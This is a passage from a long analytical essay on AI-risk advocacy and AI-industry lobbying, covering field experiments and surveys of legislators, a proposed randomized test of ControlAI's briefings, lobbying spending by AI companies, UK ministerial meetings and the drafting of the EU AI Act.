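His answer about outside help is harder to defend. When a Fox News presenter asked whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign, he replied, "Not at all." Pirate Wires later said it had seen an email in which a communications firm tried to book him for an interview the day after he resigned. The firm's past clients include Yudkowsky, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of the investigation, *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Using a publicist is not improper, and Pirate Wires did not dispute what Coxon said about the risk. Even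 the AI researcher Goertzel (2026), one of his harshest critics, writes in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that his fears seem heartfelt. But much of the force of Coxon's warning came from people's trust in him, and a misleading answer on television gave officials who disliked the message an easy reason to ignore it.

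## Experiments and surveys with legislators and their staff

The advocates' reports on their briefings have no comparison group. Researchers can create one in a field experiment by randomly choosing which legislators hear from an advocate. The experiments closest to this subject tested emails about milder AI risks, or lobbying on ordinary matters such as veterans' benefits and student aid, so applying their results to warnings about extinction takes some guesswork.

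### Getting legislators' attention

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). They randomly assigned each office to receive a story, expert information or, for comparison, a description of the think tank. Each type came in one version about technological competition and one about ethics. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives two examples of the stories, one about the rivalry between the US and China and one about the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. The researchers recorded which offices clicked on a link to read more, or signed up for or attended a webinar.

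Expert information raised this kind of engagement by 28 per cent over the comparison group and stories raised it by 34 per cent. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. These are relative increases, so the absolute changes may be smaller than they sound. If 10 per cent of the comparison group had engaged, a 34 per cent rise would bring the figure to 13.4 per cent. Legislators of both parties showed as much interest in ethics as in competition.

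The result suggests that an advocate needn't present AI as an economic race to get a legislator's attention. But clicking is a much earlier step than accepting a meeting, and a legislator can pay attention to a message without supporting its cause. In *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that using stories in messages about childcare policy can reduce state legislators' support for it.

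Most emails to legislators get no answer. In another experiment, Cornell researchers sent about 7,000 state legislators more than 32,000 messages that looked like letters from constituents. Legislators answered 17.3 per cent of those written by people and 15.4 per cent of those written by GPT-3, an early language model (Blackwood, 2023, *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*). Politicians have a good reason to answer constituents, so an unknown advocate probably shouldn't expect a much better rate from a single email. This is a reason to write repeatedly, as García Martínez does.

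Campaign donations affect whom a visitor gets to meet. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with CREDO, an advocacy group that tried to arrange meetings between 191 congressional offices and its members in their districts. All the members due to attend had donated to campaigns, but CREDO mentioned this only to randomly chosen offices. Those offices made senior policymakers available three to four times as often as the others. *How Campaign Money Facilitates Access to Policymakers* (2015), the American Journal of Political Science's summary of the experiment, explains that most earlier evidence on contributions could not separate cause from effect.

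Only 2.4 per cent of offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff when donations weren't mentioned, according to an article quoted on Election Law Blog. That would be fewer than five offices even if all 191 were counted, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the direction is clear. The low figure fits Akash Wasil's experience of meeting mostly junior staffers in 2023. A company whose executives donate could expect to start with more senior people. However, Kalla and Broockman measured access, and a meeting with a chief of staff doesn't necessarily change a vote.

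### Changing a public position

Briefings can change what legislators publicly support, at least when an insider gives them. Zelizer (2018) tested this in a Southern state legislature in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*. He worked for a caucus, a group of legislators with a common interest, and met about 75 members, he says in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and picked four at random for each member.

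This design deals with the selection effect that makes ControlAI's conversion rate hard to interpret. Zelizer briefed each member on four bills and not on the other twelve, so a member who enjoys meetings or already favours the cause appears in both the briefed and unbriefed groups. Just under 10 per cent of members cosponsored a typical bill, and a briefing added about 5 percentage points.

Five points is a large gain on such a low base, but outside lobbyists have not been able to repeat it. For *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) persuaded three lobbyists to inform randomly chosen legislators about bills the lobbyists were actually working on. The researchers ran four experiments between 2016 and 2018, one in the Southern legislature and three in a well-staffed Northern one. They measured support by counting cosponsors in the South and legislators who tweeted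 support in the North.

| Who gave the information | How | Support without it | Support with it | Adjusted effect, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' advocate, South, 2016 | In person | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| Caucus staffer, South, 2016 | In person | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 (3.1) |
| A college's lobbyist, North, 2016 | Email | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| The same lobbyist, North, 2017 | Email and post | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
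| Head of a college association, North, 2018 | Email | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The veterans' advocate is the closest match to an adviser from ControlAI. He was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who believed in his cause, knew many members, and met 22 of the 24 assigned to him, but his briefings made no measurable difference. Doubling the standard error gives a margin of about four points either way, so the briefings may have helped or hurt a little but probably didn't have an effect as large as the one Zelizer found.

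Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust information from a nonpartisan staffer and are wary of the same information from a lobbyist. This is plausible, but their experiment supports it only weakly. The staffer's apparent lead of more than ten points shrinks to four after adjustment, because two popular bills happened to be assigned disproportionately to the staffer. The remaining gap between the staffer and the advocate is 5.2 points, with a standard error of roughly 3.7 if the two estimates are independent, so it could easily have arisen by chance. Zelizer's earlier experiment is better evidence that staffers persuade legislators.

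The Northern results depend on very few tweets. In 2016, for instance, there were six from legislators who did not receive the research report and three from those who did. The college's lobbyist also asked every legislator to tweet, and only the report was randomly assigned, so the experiment measured the effect of the information but not of the request. A ControlAI briefing combines the two. If information has as little effect there as it did in this experiment, many of the nearly 50 per cent who sign may be responding to a personal request from someone they were already inclined to help.

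An AI briefing may change more minds, because most parliamentarians García Martínez met knew little about AI, whereas state legislators already know that veterans deserve help. But a startling claim from an outsider requires more trust than figures about student aid, and ControlAI's advisers usually haven't met the parliamentarians they brief.

Other experiments suggest that the setting and the messenger can matter as much as the content. Camp and colleagues cite a study by Christian Grose and others in which lobbying legislators' staffers raised the legislators' public support by 12 points when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner, but not when they met at the capitol. In another study, by Alan Yan, a phone call from an interest group's employee had no effect on state legislators, while calls from constituents seemed to have some. Yan's result modestly supports PauseAI's practice of sending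 constituents to congressional offices.

These findings don't show that industry lobbying is harmless. Camp and colleagues left party leaders out of their first Northern experiment because the lobbyist needed to contact all of them, and in 2018 they also left out the heads of key committees. Hall and Deardorff would expect a lobbyist to value these legislators most. The bills were also nearly finished, so the experiments couldn't detect any influence on the drafting. The lobbyists asked for support, while a company that dislikes a bill often wants legislators to do nothing. *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures*, published by the Scholars Strategy Network, describes persuading legislators to kill a bill as a common strategy in its own right.

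### What officials already believe

Surveys show what officials tell a researcher who isn't asking for their support, though they can't measure the effect of a briefing. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents for *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*. CivicPulse, a non-profit that specialises in such surveys, drew separate random samples in spring 2022, when 524 officials completed the survey, and in May and June 2023, when 504 did.

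ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (preprint, January 2025) reports that support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent, and that by the second survey most Republicans favoured it. With samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a change of more than six points. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes, but it seems likely that a product anyone could try changed more officials' minds than a typical briefing does.

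These officials worried mostly about surveillance, misinformation, political polarisation and jobs. Many felt they knew too little to make decisions about AI and didn't expect to have to make any soon. They don't write the rules for frontier developers, so their support for "regulation" is weak evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence. It does suggest that advocates who ask for some form of oversight start with more sympathy than they may expect.

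State legislators are closer to the decisions, but far fewer of them answered. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) invited 7,355 of them to take a survey in December 2021, and 129 offices responded, or about 2 per cent. The sample resembles the full population in sex, chamber and length of service, but overrepresents Republicans. It may also overrepresent legislators who care about AI, since those with no interest in it would be unlikely to open the email.

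Of those who answered, 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no clear difference between the parties. Asked to choose between two views, 73 per cent said social and ethical risks were a major concern, and 27 per cent said they would not be too difficult to address. The parties disagreed about how to regulate, with 67 per cent of Democrats but only 38 per cent of Republicans wanting formal government regulation. Republicans also ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did when asked whom to listen to. Both parties ranked academics second on ethical and social questions, which supports ControlAI's decision to open its briefings with scientists' names.

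Jacobson and colleagues add case studies in which the parties agreed more easily when AI looked like a new problem than when it seemed to extend an old dispute. In Idaho in 2019, a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial struggled while its supporters talked about racial bias. After they dropped the requirement to show that the software was free of bias but kept the demand for transparency, the Republican legislature passed the bill unanimously. In Colorado two years later, a bill on AI in insurance pricing was mainly about discrimination and passed on a party-line vote.

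Human extinction fits that description well, because neither party has spent decades arguing about it. This may be why García Martínez found so little difference between Labour and Conservative meetings. But legislators also take their positions from party leaders, and in September 2026 President Trump called the danger a hoax. Surveys from 2021 to 2023 can't show how many Republicans would now follow him.

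Advocates must also deal with congressional staffers' beliefs about voters. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior staffers and compared their guesses about constituents' opinions with estimates of those opinions. The guesses were systematically wrong, and more so among staffers who relied more on business and conservative groups for policy information. Staffers also tended to assume that voters shared their own views.

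The link between contact with interest groups and misjudging voters is a correlation. Contact with companies may mislead staffers, or staffers who already misjudge voters may prefer to talk to companies. Either would be a problem for AI safety advocates, who often cite polls showing that the public wants regulation. A staffer who hears mostly from technology firms may not believe that the legislator's own voters agree with the poll. Messages from constituents could help, although an office may discount them if they look like part of a campaign.

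### The advantage of the status quo

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors, tracks issues rather than the individual legislators studied in the experiments above. The researchers randomly sampled 98 issues on which lobbyists were active in Washington, interviewed people on the different sides, and checked the outcome of each issue up to four years later. On about six in ten, policy had not changed. The side with more money won only slightly more often, but defenders of existing policy had a strong advantage.

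Money may have more influence than its weak link with outcomes suggests. Each side in these disputes was usually a mixed coalition, so a rich company often had another rich company against it. Existing law also reflects earlier contests, so wealthy interests may have got most of what they wanted before the period studied. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025), a more recent study of votes in Congress, likewise estimates only modest effects on votes. It uses campaign contributions as a stand-in for lobbying contacts and finds that conservative groups tend to lobby legislators from conservative districts. A member who votes with a lobbyist may therefore have been likely to vote that way anyway.

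For a campaign such as ControlAI's, the advantage of the status quo matters more than the gap in budgets, because a new law has to pass many stages and an opponent has to stop it at only one. If a bill must pass five stages and has an independent 60 per cent chance at each, its overall chance is about 8 per cent. If advocates raise its chance in one committee to 80 per cent, the total rises to about 10 per cent. If a company's lobbyists halve its chance at one stage to 30 per cent, the total falls to about 4 per cent. A real bill's stages aren't independent, and a British government with a large majority can carry a bill through most of them, which is one reason to concentrate on ministers in Britain.

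This also makes success rates a poor way to compare advocates with developers. If most proposals fail anyway, a company that opposes every AI bill will look successful even if its lobbyists achieve nothing, while an effective campaign for a new law will usually have failed so far. A fair comparison would require knowing how many bills die when nobody opposes them. Few legislatures keep the necessary records, but Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin record each organisation's position on individual bills, and Butler and Miller (2022) used these data in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement*. Researchers could use the same records to follow AI bills in those states.

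Developers lose the advantage when they want a new law themselves. A company that asks Congress to override state AI laws has to get a measure through every stage, while its opponents need to stop it only once. But delay still hurts the advocates more, because they believe time is short and developers can keep building more capable systems while the law stays the same. Baumgartner and his co-authors found that when policy did change, it usually changed substantially. That gives the advocates some hope, because it means years without visible progress don't prove that an effort was wasted, though they don't prove it was useful either.

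### A test of open briefings

ControlAI could measure the effect of its briefings, without cancelling any, by randomising the order of its invitations. Someone outside the organisation would list the legislators it hasn't yet briefed, group them by party and previous interest in AI, and randomly assign half of each group to an early wave. The advisers would invite the early half now and the rest after six months. Just before the second wave, people who didn't know which legislator was in which half would search the public record for questions and speeches about the risk of extinction, and for legislators' names on relevant bills and amendments. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, by Scott, Collier and colleagues, reports an earlier randomised trial on state legislators' use of research in public discourse.

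Signatures on the campaign statement would have to be measured differently, because members can't sign a text they haven't seen. ControlAI could email the statement to both halves on the same day, as the college's lobbyist did with his request for tweets. The difference in signatures between the halves would then show what the invitation and briefing added to the request.

The comparison must include everyone the advisers invited, including those who did not come. Otherwise the selection effect returns, because the early half would contain only willing members while the waiting half would contain everybody. Including everyone dilutes the measured effect. If a fifth of those invited accept, and a briefing makes an accepting member 10 percentage points more likely to speak up, the early half will differ from the waiting half by only 2 percentage points.

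That dilution largely determines how many legislators the test needs. Call the share who act in the waiting group p₁ and the share in the early group p₂. The number required in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The table applies the formula to some plausible cases. It assumes an effect of 40 points on signing, which is a little below ControlAI's reported conversion rate, and 10 points on public action. The second figure is twice the effect Zelizer found for cosponsorship. It is also close to the rate of roughly 12.5 per cent implied by the 20 public statements that lgonza credits to the briefings, out of about 160 meetings.

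| Outcome | Stage at which chance decides | Assumed acceptance | Waiting group | Early group | Legislators per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the statement | Invitation | 20% | 3% | 11% | 156 | 312 |
| Signs the statement | Invitation | 10% | 3% | 7% | 463 | 926 |
| Acts on the public record | Invitation | 20% | 5% | 7% | 2,210 | 4,420 |
| Acts on the public record | Invitation | 40% | 5% | 9% | 635 | 1,270 |
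| Acts on the public record | After acceptance | Everyone in the test | 5% | 15% | 138 | 276 |

In the House of Commons, perhaps 480 of the 650 members could take part, after excluding ministers and those who have already signed or had a briefing. That is enough to test the effect on signatures if a fifth of members accept a briefing, but not if only a tenth do. It is far too few to test the effect on speeches and questions by randomising invitations. The roughly 7,300 US state legislators would be enough, but the advisers would have to give about 440 briefings to the half invited first alone, nearly three times as many as ControlAI has reported in Britain.

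Randomizing members after they accept a briefing avoids the dilution and needs only 276 people. The result would apply only to legislators willing to attend a briefing, but ControlAI's conversion rate describes the same group, so the test would show how much of that rate is due to the briefings. Some members would be annoyed to wait six months for a meeting they had agreed to. A shorter delay would be more polite but would leave less time for anyone to act.

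Growing attention to AI would make an effect harder to detect. If events had already prompted 20 per cent of the waiting members to speak about extinction, detecting a rise to 30 per cent would take 291 legislators per group instead of 138. Briefed members would also talk to some colleagues in the waiting half. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, treats cues from other legislators as a common source of policy information alongside staff briefings. Such conversations would make the two halves more alike and the briefings look less effective than they were. Running the test across many state legislatures, with whole chambers in the early or waiting group, would limit this problem but require a larger sample.

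The same method could settle part of the argument over open briefings versus the inside approach. The advisers would randomly assign each member who accepts a meeting to hear either the full warning about extinction or a briefing that leads with nearer dangers such as cyberattacks, then ask all of them to support the same measure. If 48 per cent agreed after one version and 28 per cent after the other, 89 meetings of each kind would probably be enough to detect the difference. The total of 178 is only slightly more than ControlAI has already held in Britain. Detecting a 10-point difference would take 381 meetings of each kind.

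## How AI developers lobby governments

In the experiments, lobbyists asked individual legislators for support and mostly failed to get it. AI developers have other ways to influence a law, and they use them mostly in private. They can hire people who know the committee staff, send an executive to see a minister, suggest the wording of a clause or pay for research that officials read.

### Which channels matter

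In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues classified the channels through which industry influences policy, drawing on 17 expert interviews from January and February 2024. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, think-tank staff and four people from European organisations. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The interviewer showed them a list of possible channels and asked which mattered most.

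| Channel | How it works | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding researchers whose work officials use | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about AI systems, or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
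| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for engineers and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored articles, joint events and ties to journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

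Companies can set the agenda without making a direct request. A company might run a workshop for officials on the main risks of AI and leave out uses it would rather not discuss, such as surveillance. It might also publish a safety policy that officials then use as the model for a law. Some companies have urged governments to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the models themselves, which would shift duties from the developer to its customers. The former staffer said that companies also like to argue about technical details, and compared this to disputing strategy with the military, which knows far more statistics and can always produce new ones.

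These numbers show how many interviews treated a channel as important, not how well it works. Wei and colleagues didn't choose the experts at random, and the list may have prompted some answers. The ranking is also more than two years old, and donations would probably rank higher now that AI companies and investors finance super PACs.

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using AI policy against their competitors, and one of them, an economist, thought the usual worry about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". David Sacks, by contrast, accused Anthropic of wanting heavy regulation to hurt start-ups.

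Wei and colleagues use "regulatory capture" for both kinds of outcome, as long as industry influence caused it and it harms the public. Most of their experts did not think American AI policy had already been captured. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are much harsher, writing of government complicity and describing the companies' control of regulation as a threat to the rule of law. Washington had moved towards deregulation between the two studies, which may explain part of the difference. Whether policy has been captured also depends on how the public interest is defined, and Wei's experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

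### Lobbyists and what they cost

A company can employ its own lobbyists or hire an outside firm. Issue One, a non-profit that campaigns against money in politics, counted 307 lobbyists working for six companies in the first quarter of 2026: Google's parent Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia and OpenAI. Thirty of them worked for firms that represented at least two of the six. In the second quarter Issue One counted 324, or about three for every five members of Congress. By comparison, ControlAI had one or two advisers in Washington.

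The companies that specialize in AI built up their lobbying quickly. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, found that OpenAI had three lobbyists in 2023 and 18 in 2024. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the same quarter of 2026, it spent about forty times as much.

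The table gives each company's spending on federal lobbying. Several of the 2025 totals come from Issue One's analysis of the filings, which Raw Story reports. Meta's total adds Issue One's figure for the first half of the year to the figures for the two later quarters in Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Anthropic's total comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and the totals for Nvidia and OpenAI come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. For 2026, the first-quarter figures come from Fortune (2026) and the third-quarter figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The figure for Microsoft is a minimum from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*.

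| Company | 2025 | A quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.1 million | $7.1 million (January–March) |
| Alphabet | $16.6 million | $4.1 million (January–March) |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | at least $2 million |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $2.15 million (July–September) |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $2.11 million (July–September) |
| OpenAI | just under $3 million | $1.53 million (July–September) |

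Anthropic's lobbying spending rose in each quarter of 2026, from $1.56 million to $1.97 million and then $2.11 million. OpenAI's rose from $1.02 million to about $1.2 million and then $1.53 million. Meta still spent more in three months than Anthropic did in nine, but the older companies' budgets are growing more slowly. Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington in First Half of 2026* puts the total for 11 technology companies and their main trade associations at $41 million, 8 per cent more than a year earlier.

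Nvidia's figures are less certain than they appear in the table. The watchdog Project On Government Oversight put Nvidia's 2025 total at $6 million, well above Issue One's figure. Infobae explains that Nvidia reports its costs under a definition in the tax code, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the lobbying law. The tax definition includes attempts to influence state legislation and public opinion, so the companies' totals don't cover quite the same work.

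Much of this lobbying money has little to do with AI. Meta also lobbies on children's online safety, and Apple, which spent a record $3.1 million in the third quarter of 2026, lobbied on tariffs and on age checks in app stores. Filings don't break down spending by subject. OpenAI and Anthropic have little business outside AI, so their totals are a fair measure of what they spend lobbying on AI, but Meta's and Alphabet's totals are only upper limits.

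Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates spending on AI lobbying by adding up what lobbying firms earned from clients for related work, which came to almost $130 million in 2025. The total overstates this work because it counts in full any report that mentions AI among several subjects, and because the search terms included "robotics" and "internet of things". But it also misses spending on companies' own lobbyists. Some of the money came from AI's opponents. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants AI companies to respect its members' copyrights, paid lobbyists over $1 million, and a songwriters' society paid its registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did.

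Counts of lobbyists also cover more than AI developers. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles at least once in 2025. That was 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 per cent in 2022. Corporate clients accounted for 82 per cent of the lobbyist-client relationships. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 such lobbyists, Microsoft 63, Meta 55 and Google 45. The list of the biggest employers also includes Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

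Tanglis and O'Grady say that this surge "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", but their counts can't show that, because Congress passes few laws on any subject and a hospital association may well want stricter duties on AI developers than OpenAI does. The counts are better evidence of whom staffers hear from. Sludge (2026) reports that lobbyists often present their visits as education about a new technology, and that academics told the Associated Press this gives lobbyists an edge over impartial policy groups. ControlAI's advisers also offer to explain AI to people who know little about it, but an office is far more likely to have heard from a company first.

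OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $6 million on federal lobbying in 2025, a modest sum for companies of their size. ControlAI, an advocacy group, has asked donors for $50 million a year, though for work in several countries. A well-funded advocacy group could easily match the two companies' disclosed lobbying spending, but the filings leave out advertising, research grants, super PACs and much of the advice that companies buy. The head of one AI defence firm told Bloomberg Government that he uses a lobbying firm for "messaging strategy". Because the lobbying firm isn't registered to lobby for him, nobody has to disclose its fees.

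### Ministerial meetings in Britain

Britain's lists of ministers' meetings show outsiders more clearly who gets access than American filings do. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between industry and the government from October 2024 to December 2025. Of these, 314 were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or about five a week. They report 8.7 industry voices at the department for every non-industry voice. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all non-industry groups together had 28. ControlAI had none at the department and about one elsewhere in government.

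The numbers aren't quite consistent. If non-industry groups had 28 meetings, a ratio of 8.7 to one implies about 244 for industry, which is 70 fewer than 314. lgonza doesn't explain the gap, which may come from how the two compilers counted meetings with several guests. The official lists describe each meeting's purpose in only a few words, so anyone counting them must also decide which of Microsoft's meetings were about AI. The exact ratio deserves little weight until someone without the compilers' ties to ControlAI repeats the count from the departments' lists. The comparison between Google and everyone outside industry is simpler, and it would hold even if the counts contained a good many errors.

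Comparing 530 meetings with one exaggerates the difference, as lgonza acknowledges. The count covers only ministers' meetings, so it leaves out ControlAI's 160 or so parliamentary briefings and any meetings between companies and backbenchers. Ministers may also meet technology companies for reasons unrelated to AI safety law, such as plans to build a data centre or sell software to the health service. A meeting about a data centre isn't an attempt to block regulation, but it gives the company a chance to bring up regulation and the minister a reason to keep the investor happy.

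Access to ministers is nevertheless more useful to a lobbyist, because a company that persuades the technology secretary to wait doesn't need to persuade 650 MPs. Twelve AI organisations also employed lobbying firms, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each employed three.

### Written proposals and trade associations

Companies also influence rules by submitting written comments. When an American agency plans a policy, it often publishes a request for comments, which anyone may answer. A large developer has lawyers and engineers who can reply to every request with detailed wording, while a small advocacy group has to choose which requests to answer. This difference matters more as governments make AI policy "through committees, consultations and comment periods", in the words of PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

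Outsiders can read formal comments and compare them with the result. In its March 2025 proposal to the US government, for example, OpenAI offered to collaborate in return for relief from regulation, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). Comments on an unpublished bill, such as the Senate draft that companies and advocates were discussing in September 2026, leave no such public record. A European expert told Wei and colleagues that this very early stage may be the most important because it determines what the draft law looks like.

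Trade associations allow companies to lobby together. The congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that these associations generally oppose any regulation of general-purpose AI. Other experts said that the largest members have the most control over an association's position, and that officials may mistake that position for the consensus of a whole industry. A company can therefore support regulation under its own name while paying dues to a group that opposes it. The group's filing doesn't show which members pushed for a position or which disagreed.

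OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, Tanglis and O'Grady report. The coalition spent $123,000 on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and $360,000 in the third. Disclosed lobbying may be a small part of what an association does. One of Wei's experts mentioned a $25 million campaign by TechNet, an association of technology companies, to advertise the benefits of AI. The campaign cost about eight times what either OpenAI or Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

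### Researchers and former officials

Universities can rarely afford the computing power to study the largest AI models, so many academics need a company's money or equipment. The company can influence research without telling academics what to conclude. It can choose projects that are useful to it, or support people who already agree with it by endowing a professorship or inviting them onto an advisory board. One researcher told Wei and colleagues about asking a group of outspoken critics of corporate influence at an AI ethics conference how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and finding that a large share had.

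The people in that anecdote were critics despite the connection, which also shows the limits of the charge. Funding probably affects which questions researchers study more than it affects their answers. The same is true of research and fellowships that AI safety donors pay for.

Hiring former officials gives a company contacts and knowledge of procedure. A top aide to Chuck Schumer left to become a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's private AI forums. One of Wei's experts mentioned this sequence, but it doesn't show that the aide obtained the second seat. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor and would have been an obvious guest.

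Such hiring can also backfire. Anthropic hired Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on AI in the Biden administration, and retained a third former Biden official, Ben Buchanan, as an adviser. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that officials complained about these appointments at a White House meeting. Anthropic also employed people who had worked for Republicans, but that evidently didn't reassure the White House.

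The experts disagreed about how much this "revolving door" mattered in early 2024, when there were few AI rules to interpret. One predicted that industry would be eager to hire whoever wrote the first rules. Officials who expect a job offer may avoid annoying a future employer, and this would not appear in any register.

### Public support and private resistance

Wei and colleagues, citing two TIME articles, write that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. In the more recent article, from April 2024, people familiar with closed meetings in Congress said that companies that had publicly endorsed regulation tended to ask for permissive or voluntary rules in those meetings. A staffer told the magazine that technology companies push back whenever someone tries to impose a requirement on them.

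These accounts come from unnamed people, some of whom may have wanted stricter laws than the companies did. They are plausible, though, because a company can sincerely support "regulation" and still oppose most of the clauses that would bind it. Wei's experts offered several explanations for why companies publicly support regulation. Some companies may put public safety first. Others may want a law that requires what they already do, which costs them little and forces competitors to catch up. One expert added that a company may back a rule when a rival's unpopular behaviour makes doing so politically useful.

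In 2025, according to Albergotti's sources, Anthropic privately lobbied members of Congress to vote against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Days later Amodei opposed the bill openly in *The New York Times*, so the company's public and private positions matched. The lobbying lost Anthropic goodwill in the White House. It is also a clear exception to what Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an AI safety advocacy group, told reporters in October 2026, which was that all the money was on the side of no regulation and no accountability.

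OpenAI's recent record is harder to interpret. In the third quarter of 2026, it lobbied on safety oversight, cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, and protection from competition law for companies that share information. These subjects fit its executives' public calls for caution that September. But, as Exame points out, a filing doesn't show whether a company wanted stronger or weaker oversight. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave his own money to a super PAC that supports the AI industry and was among its largest funders.

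The *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that AI companies were spending more to halt tougher regulation and to influence rules on data centres and on testing advanced models. PYMNTS's report on the article quotes Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, who says the companies want government support as much as they want to deter regulation. Anthropic's filing for the third quarter mentions export controls, children's safety and a bill to make data-centre developers pay for their electricity. Some of these could earn or cost a company more than a safety law would.

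### The EU AI Act, from draft to text

An outsider who wants to link lobbying to a change in the law needs to know what a company asked for and then compare successive drafts. This is easier to do for the European Union's AI Act than for any American bill, because several drafts and some of the companies' papers became public. The European Commission's proposal, published in April 2021, sorted AI by use and set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit decisions. It had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which customers can put to many uses.

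In 2022 the EU's governments discussed extending some of the requirements for high-risk AI to general-purpose systems. That September, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper, which TIME later obtained through freedom of information requests. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was by itself "not a high-risk system", although people might use it in high-risk ways. It also objected to an amendment that could have classed a system as high-risk for generating text or images that people might mistake for human work, arguing that a separate duty to label such content was enough.

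The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain that amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves. TIME reported that the text also included other changes OpenAI had proposed. A written request followed by a matching change is about the strongest evidence of lobbying influence available, but it isn't proof. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, and legislators may have decided for themselves that a category based on use didn't suit a system without a fixed use.

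After the success of ChatGPT, Parliament also added duties that developers had not asked for, covering "foundation models", large models that others build on. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks and register their models. OpenAI had apparently kept its products out of one category but now faced these new obligations. Sam Altman had said in May that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the remark within days.

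France, Germany and Italy tried to remove those obligations in November 2023, in the last weeks of negotiation, and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. France and Germany hoped their young companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, would compete with American developers. Two of Wei's experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister and co-founder of Mistral, who lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. Others said lobbyists appealed to national interests. An expert at an EU think tank described attempts to widen an exemption for open-source models and to raise the amount of computing power at which a model counts as advanced.

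The December 2023 compromise kept the duties binding. Every developer of a general-purpose model must supply technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless their models pose a systemic risk.

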